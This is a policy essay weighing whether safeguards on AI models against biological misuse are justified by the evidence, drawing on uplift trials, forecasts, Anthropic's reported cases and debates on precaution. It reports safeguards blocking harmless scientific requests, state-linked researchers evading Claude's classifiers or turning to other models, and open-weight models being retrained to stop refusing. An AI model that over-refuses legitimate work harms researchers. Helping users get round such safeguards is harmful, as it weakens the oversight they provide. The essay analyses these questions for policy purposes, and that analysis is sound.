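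Anthropic says the classifier worked as intended in the venom and toxin cases, because its purpose is to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that developers should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

The company does not assert that any of these people intended harm. It describes the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats." In a review of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

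Some press coverage omitted this distinction. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* begins by saying that scientists used the models "to develop biological weapons". As with the Ebola forecast of 2014, the news story left out a qualification that was in the original document. If these laboratories never produce a weapon, readers of such stories may decide that Anthropic raised a false alarm, although it never predicted that they would produce one.

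The cases also do not show that safeguards averted an attack. The people involved were working scientists, several with state support, who would probably have continued their research without Claude. In the chikungunya case, some requests went to other companies' models after being blocked, so the safeguards may have reduced Claude's help more than the total help the scientists received. Because the scientists were professionals, the cases provide little evidence about whether AI would enable a novice to make a weapon, the concern that originally motivated ASL-3.

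None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The stronger safeguards may have kept these users away, or the users may never have tried those models. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account, because the company withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable, and it sells the kind of vetted access it recommends. An independent reviewer who read the conversations could judge how much Claude had helped and whether the blocked requests were more dangerous than those it answered.

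## Whether the paradox justifies safeguards when measured uplift is low

Defenders of biosecurity safeguards on AI models cannot dismiss the best laboratory evidence of low uplift as a case of the prevention paradox, in which the danger looks small only because the safeguards are working. Active Site's novices used models without safety classifiers, so their results count against the view that mid-2025 models gave beginners a great deal of help in a laboratory.

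The trial was small and the models it tested are now old, but a larger trial with newer models can overcome these limits. The paradox could explain low measured uplift only in trials that left safeguards on, such as RAND's.

No publicly known biological attack has depended on help from an AI model, and leading companies have had stronger safeguards in place since 2025. The absence of such attacks doesn't prove that the safeguards worked or that they were unnecessary, because these attacks are so rare that a few years without one would be likely with or without them.

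The record is similar for AI tools built for biology, such as programs that design proteins. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, knew of no case in which anyone had misused one to cause real harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The lack of known harm from these mostly unprotected tools is weak evidence that safeguards are unnecessary, because the record would probably look the same even if the tools were dangerous in the wrong hands. Using them well takes training and a laboratory, and very few people who have both want to kill anyone.

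### What a quiet 2028 would show

Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial and to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. The forecasters then estimated the chance again, supposing that a repeat of the trial with 2026 models had found five-fold uplift, with 25% of the AI group completing the core tasks compared with 5% of the internet group. The median rose to 0.7%.

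Suppose an observer thinks the true annual risk of an outbreak is equally likely to be 0.3% or 0.7%. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, the observer's belief in the higher risk should fall from 50% to 49.9%. If the risk stayed constant, ten such years would lower that belief to 49%, and it would take about 345 to lower it to 20%. An outbreak in 2028 would raise it from 50% to only 70%, and people would still have to find out whether AI contributed.

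These figures are only illustrative and don't measure what AI adds. The forecasts include accidents such as laboratory leaks, which safeguards on AI models would mostly not prevent. The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

An increase in risk too small to observe can still cause large losses on average. If an outbreak kills 100,000 people and costs $1 trillion, an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual risk means an average of 400 more deaths and $4 billion more in costs each year. These assumed outbreak figures are minimums, and a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would far exceed both.

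On these assumptions, the extra loss would be $4 billion a year if models give five-fold uplift. The safeguards are worth less than that, because their expected benefit is the $4 billion multiplied by the chance that a developer's model gives that much uplift and by the share of the extra risk that the safeguards remove. With a 10% chance and safeguards that remove half the extra risk, the benefit is $200 million a year, so the safeguards are worth having only if they cost less than that.

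The result also depends heavily on the baseline annual risk of an outbreak. If strong uplift doubles that risk, it adds $50 million a year in expected losses for a forecaster who puts the baseline at 0.005%, and $10 billion for one who puts it at 1%. People who agree about every trial can therefore disagree about whether safeguards are worthwhile.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing that Active Site had found little uplift. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a sensible reaction, since the trial was evidence about one way AI might add to the risk, and much of the risk does not involve novices using AI.

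### The case for acting before trials show danger

AI models keep improving at biology, so a finding of low uplift may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Bengio and colleagues show that leading models approach or exceed experts' scores on a range of tests related to biological and chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that such progress is reducing the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. The warning is a judgement and adds no measurement. Test scores have overstated practical help before, as Active Site's trial showed. Still, it would be surprising if models kept improving at biology for years without becoming more useful to people in laboratories.

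Luca Righetti, who helped run that trial, described the timing problem in an essay published by METR in February 2026. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. He thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such work, not of money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. He proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker written tests for the models that come out in between.

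Safeguards also take time to build, and Righetti estimates that teams of engineers spent months developing recent classifiers. A company that started only after a trial had found serious uplift would have to withhold its model or leave it poorly protected for months. He therefore separates the question of when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. The American government failed to make a similar distinction in 1976, when it decided in one step to make a swine flu vaccine and give it to everybody.

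A company can develop safeguards early without blocking anyone's questions. Righetti also favours switching them on early, because user complaints help developers refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports him, since the company removed most of the unnecessary blocks within about two months. But until then, users had harmless requests blocked. A company could learn some of the same things by first running a new classifier without enforcing it and recording what it would have blocked.

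A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards at any time. This supports acting early, since the company can loosen precautions that turn out to be needless, but it also supports waiting, since the company can tighten them if a later trial finds more danger. Righetti thinks waiting a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

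However, safeguards that are too strict are easier to correct than safeguards that are too loose. A scientist whose harmless question the model refuses can ask again if the safeguards are loosened two months later, and has lost two months. Tightening the safeguards after the model has helped someone plan an attack does not take that help back.

Righetti accepts waiting in other cases, but not for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. People who have downloaded the weights can keep copies, train the model to stop refusing, and run it where no company can see what they ask. The developer must therefore choose its precautions before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models withstood such retraining ten times as well when harmful material had been removed from their training data as when defences were added later, though removing it may also remove useful knowledge.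 The case for acting on incomplete evidence is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

### The case against

A person can argue for safeguards whatever the result. They can say that an attack shows the world needs safeguards, that the absence of an attack shows the safeguards worked, and that the next model may be more dangerous even if a trial finds low uplift. Any of these claims may be true, but a person who relies on all of them can never discover that the safeguards are unnecessary.

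The phrase "could not rule out" is open to this criticism. A trial can only rule out effects above a certain size, and ruling out smaller ones takes more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, Active Site would have needed roughly 600 to 800 participants instead of 153. A company that keeps its safeguards until someone rules out uplift, without specifying how much uplift, may keep them forever.

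Safeguards also have drawbacks in every year without an attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI could speed up work on vaccines and drugs against the same threats, so a classifier that delays a vaccine researcher increases one biological risk while reducing another.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a general argument of this kind. He criticises a strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and requires those who create the risk to prove that the activity is safe. Sunstein objects that every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle, taken literally, forbids every choice and "leads in no directions at all".

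Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so a possible attack worries them more than a cure that arrives late. They easily imagine vivid dangers and often forget to ask how likely those dangers are. They also overlook the side effects of regulation.

Anthropic's 2025 policy partly resembled the strong precautionary principle, because uncertainty alone could trigger stronger safeguards. But the policy covered only a few kinds of weapon, and Anthropic still released the model. Sunstein himself accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, as with spending against terrorism. He wants regulators to consider the risks that regulation creates as well as those it reduces. A developer can do this by estimating both how much research its safeguards delay and how much harm they might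 prevent.

AI developers can gain commercially by exaggerating a danger or by playing it down. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, and a company can charge vetted customers for abilities it withholds from everyone else. But restrictions also annoy customers and slow releases. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was too uncertain. We therefore can't tell from an AI company's interests whether it is exaggerating, but those interests are a good reason to have outsiders run the trials, or at least check the results.

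Developers could also lose the public's trust if they make alarming claims and no harm follows. Research on this cry-wolf effect mostly concerns weather warnings, and its results are mixed. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its safeguards separate from its publicity, since a classifier works just as well without a dramatic announcement.

### How much evidence is enough

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it offers no guidance on when to act.

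The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to change. A company can revise a classifier within weeks, while major laws usually take years to pass and can be hard to repeal. Governments could also reduce doubt about the real danger by giving qualified researchers a legal and secure way to study directly how AI helps with weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who do such studies may accidentally break national security laws or treaties. This is one reason they use harmless substitutes, which leave more doubt.

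Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in late 2024 and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. Studies had found that language models offered little or no benefit over the internet. Those studies looked mainly at information and planning, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They want research on every step between a harmful intention and actual harm, and policy based on that research.

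The review is now two years old, and later trials with computer tasks have found much larger effects. The point about remaining barriers is also weaker than it sounds, because those barriers keep the danger small but do not cancel AI's contribution. If an attack has five stages and a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all five is 1 in 100,000. If AI doubles the chance at one stage and the other four stay as hard as before, the overall chance doubles to 2 in 100,000.

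This example assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. If AI mostly helps people who would fail at a later stage anyway, the overall chance of success rises by much less. Finding out whether this is the case would take research on the whole chain, which Peppin and colleagues recommend.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that the need for tacit knowledge is as high a barrier as people think. They argue that safety assessments that rely on it may create false confidence. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive. A single case from chemistry is limited evidence about biology, but it shows that a determined person can sometimes master difficult practical work. Volunteers in a trial may be less determined.

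Despite their findings, Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing AI's potential to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible". Peppin's co-authors included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who have taken different positions on how much proof governments need before they regulate AI. People who read the biological evidence similarly can evidently still disagree about what to do.

In 2024 Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. This standard helps prevent costly rules aimed at the wrong danger, which do harm of their own and take attention away from better-documented problems.

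Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard leads people to neglect dangers that are hard to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and they think this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine safe flights prove very little, because even if one launch in 50 ended in disaster, the chance of nine safe launches in a row would be 83%.

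They also complain that five of the 17 authors had business affiliations the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with AI. But they think it is a reason to act now on rules about how developers work, such as duties to assess risks, report incidents and allow outside testing, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such measures and argue that most would be a small burden on companies, since leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

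This is a better argument for trials and monitoring than for blocking biology questions. A classifier restricts what people can do with a model, so by the same reasoning, weak evidence counts somewhat against using one. But Casper and colleagues were writing about laws. A company that restricts its own product and can quickly reverse the decision needs less evidence than a government that binds every company.

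People who want strong evidence before burdensome rules can accept most of the 15 measures, because reporting and testing require little commitment from anyone. It is harder to decide how much a company should inconvenience legitimate researchers until better trials are available.

### How AI biology compares with the earlier cases

Disputes about past warnings were easier to settle when people understood how the harm would happen, could measure what would have happened without precautions, or could find a comparison group.

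| Case | Mechanism | Evidence about the counterfactual | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Known from the code | Tests with clocks set forward | Countries and firms that did little |
| Ozone | Known from chemistry | Simulations with well-tested parts | None, apart from one breach of the treaty |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Known for flu in general | The virus stopped spreading before vaccination | Countries with no comparable programme |
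| COVID-19 | Known | Measured death rate among the infected | Sweden, roughly |
| AI and biology | Known for some steps | Trials with safeguards off | Open-weight models, roughly |

Before 2000, engineers could find the line of code that the Y2K bug would cause to fail. Nobody can trace in the same way how an AI model's answer would lead to an outbreak. Researchers know some of the tasks models help with, but not whether that help would be enough for someone to cause an outbreak. The situation is more like March 1976, when specialists understood how a new flu virus could cause a pandemic but did not know whether that year's swine flu would.

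The evidence about what would happen without safeguards is better here than in most of the other cases. Researchers can remove a model's safeguards and measure how much it helps the people who use it, and they can repeat this for each new model. But laboratory trials can't measure how many people would try to use a model for an attack, and that number is unknown.

Open-weight models are the closest parallel to the countries that did little about Y2K, because users can remove their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best of them were less than a year behind the leading closed models. If safeguards on hosted models are what prevents attacks, some people should eventually carry out attacks using open-weight models of similar ability. If none did, that would be only slight evidence against the view that such models are very dangerous, because attacks would be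 rare either way.

The comparison could also mislead because an attacker blocked on a hosted model may switch to an open-weight one. The safeguards could then seem to have prevented an attack that had only moved elsewhere. Nobody monitors a model running on a private computer, so failed attempts may leave no record. Hosted models do leave records, but these can be hard to interpret. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not tell whether the research it had interrupted was legitimate.

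Open-weight models would be more useful as a comparison group in a trial. One group could use only the internet, a second an open-weight model without safeguards, and a third a leading hosted model without safeguards, all on harmless tasks. The difference between the first two would show how much help is already available to anyone. The difference between the second and third would show how much the hosted model adds, which is the help its safeguards are meant to restrict. If that difference were close to zero, the safeguards would inconvenience researchers and provide very little protection.

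Developers can also test how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model before they release it. OpenAI did this in 2025 by retraining its gpt-oss models for harmful uses, and reported that they still did not reach its "High" threshold.

Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already exists. It is the right measure for judging one release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, the total rises to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

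If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by less than a year, safeguards on hosted models mainly provide a delay, which is valuable if people use it to strengthen other defences. Bengio and colleagues list several, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, earlier detection of outbreaks, and stockpiles of vaccines and medicines. DNA checks work no matter which AI model an attacker has used, and early detection and stockpiles also help against natural outbreaks. Money spent on these defences would not be wasted if AI uplift stayed low.

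### What a justification should state in advance

A developer that restricts a model without proof of danger should publish the level of uplift it would treat as serious. "Meaningful help for novices" is too vague a threshold, because people can argue about whether any result meets it. A usable threshold specifies who the users are, what they have to do, what they are compared with and how large the difference must be. For example, a developer could treat uplift as serious if novices using the model succeed at a fixed set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices using only the internet.

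A developer should also say, before seeing the result, what result would lead it to loosen the safeguards, because otherwise it could choose a limit that gives the answer it wants. For example, the 95% interval for Active Site's combined estimate of uplift had an upper end of 2.62. That would have been low enough to loosen safeguards under a rule that required the whole interval to be below 3, but not under a rule that required it to be below 2.

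The trial would have to test the model in question or a more capable one, with its safeguards off. It should include trained biologists as well as novices, because biologists may benefit earlier, and a threshold based only on novices could give a late warning.

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, because they will be harder to run than trials with beginners. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in original research is difficult to define. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, so researchers could give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that person's two results.

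Righetti also recommends recording predictions before a trial begins. A developer could likewise record how likely it thinks a real-world attack is in the coming year, with and without its safeguards. If both figures are below 1%, neither the developer nor its critics could reasonably cite a year without an attack as proof that the safeguards worked or were unnecessary.

Finally, the developer should set a review date. Righetti's proposal for two trials a year suggests a review about every six months. The developer should also say what will happen if there is no suitable trial by then. It has little reason to pay for a trial if the safeguards continue by default, but if they lapse automatically, a laboratory delay could leave a dangerous model without them. A reasonable compromise would let the developer extend the safeguards only if it published its reasons, an estimate of how many legitimate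 requests they had blocked, and a date for the missing trial.
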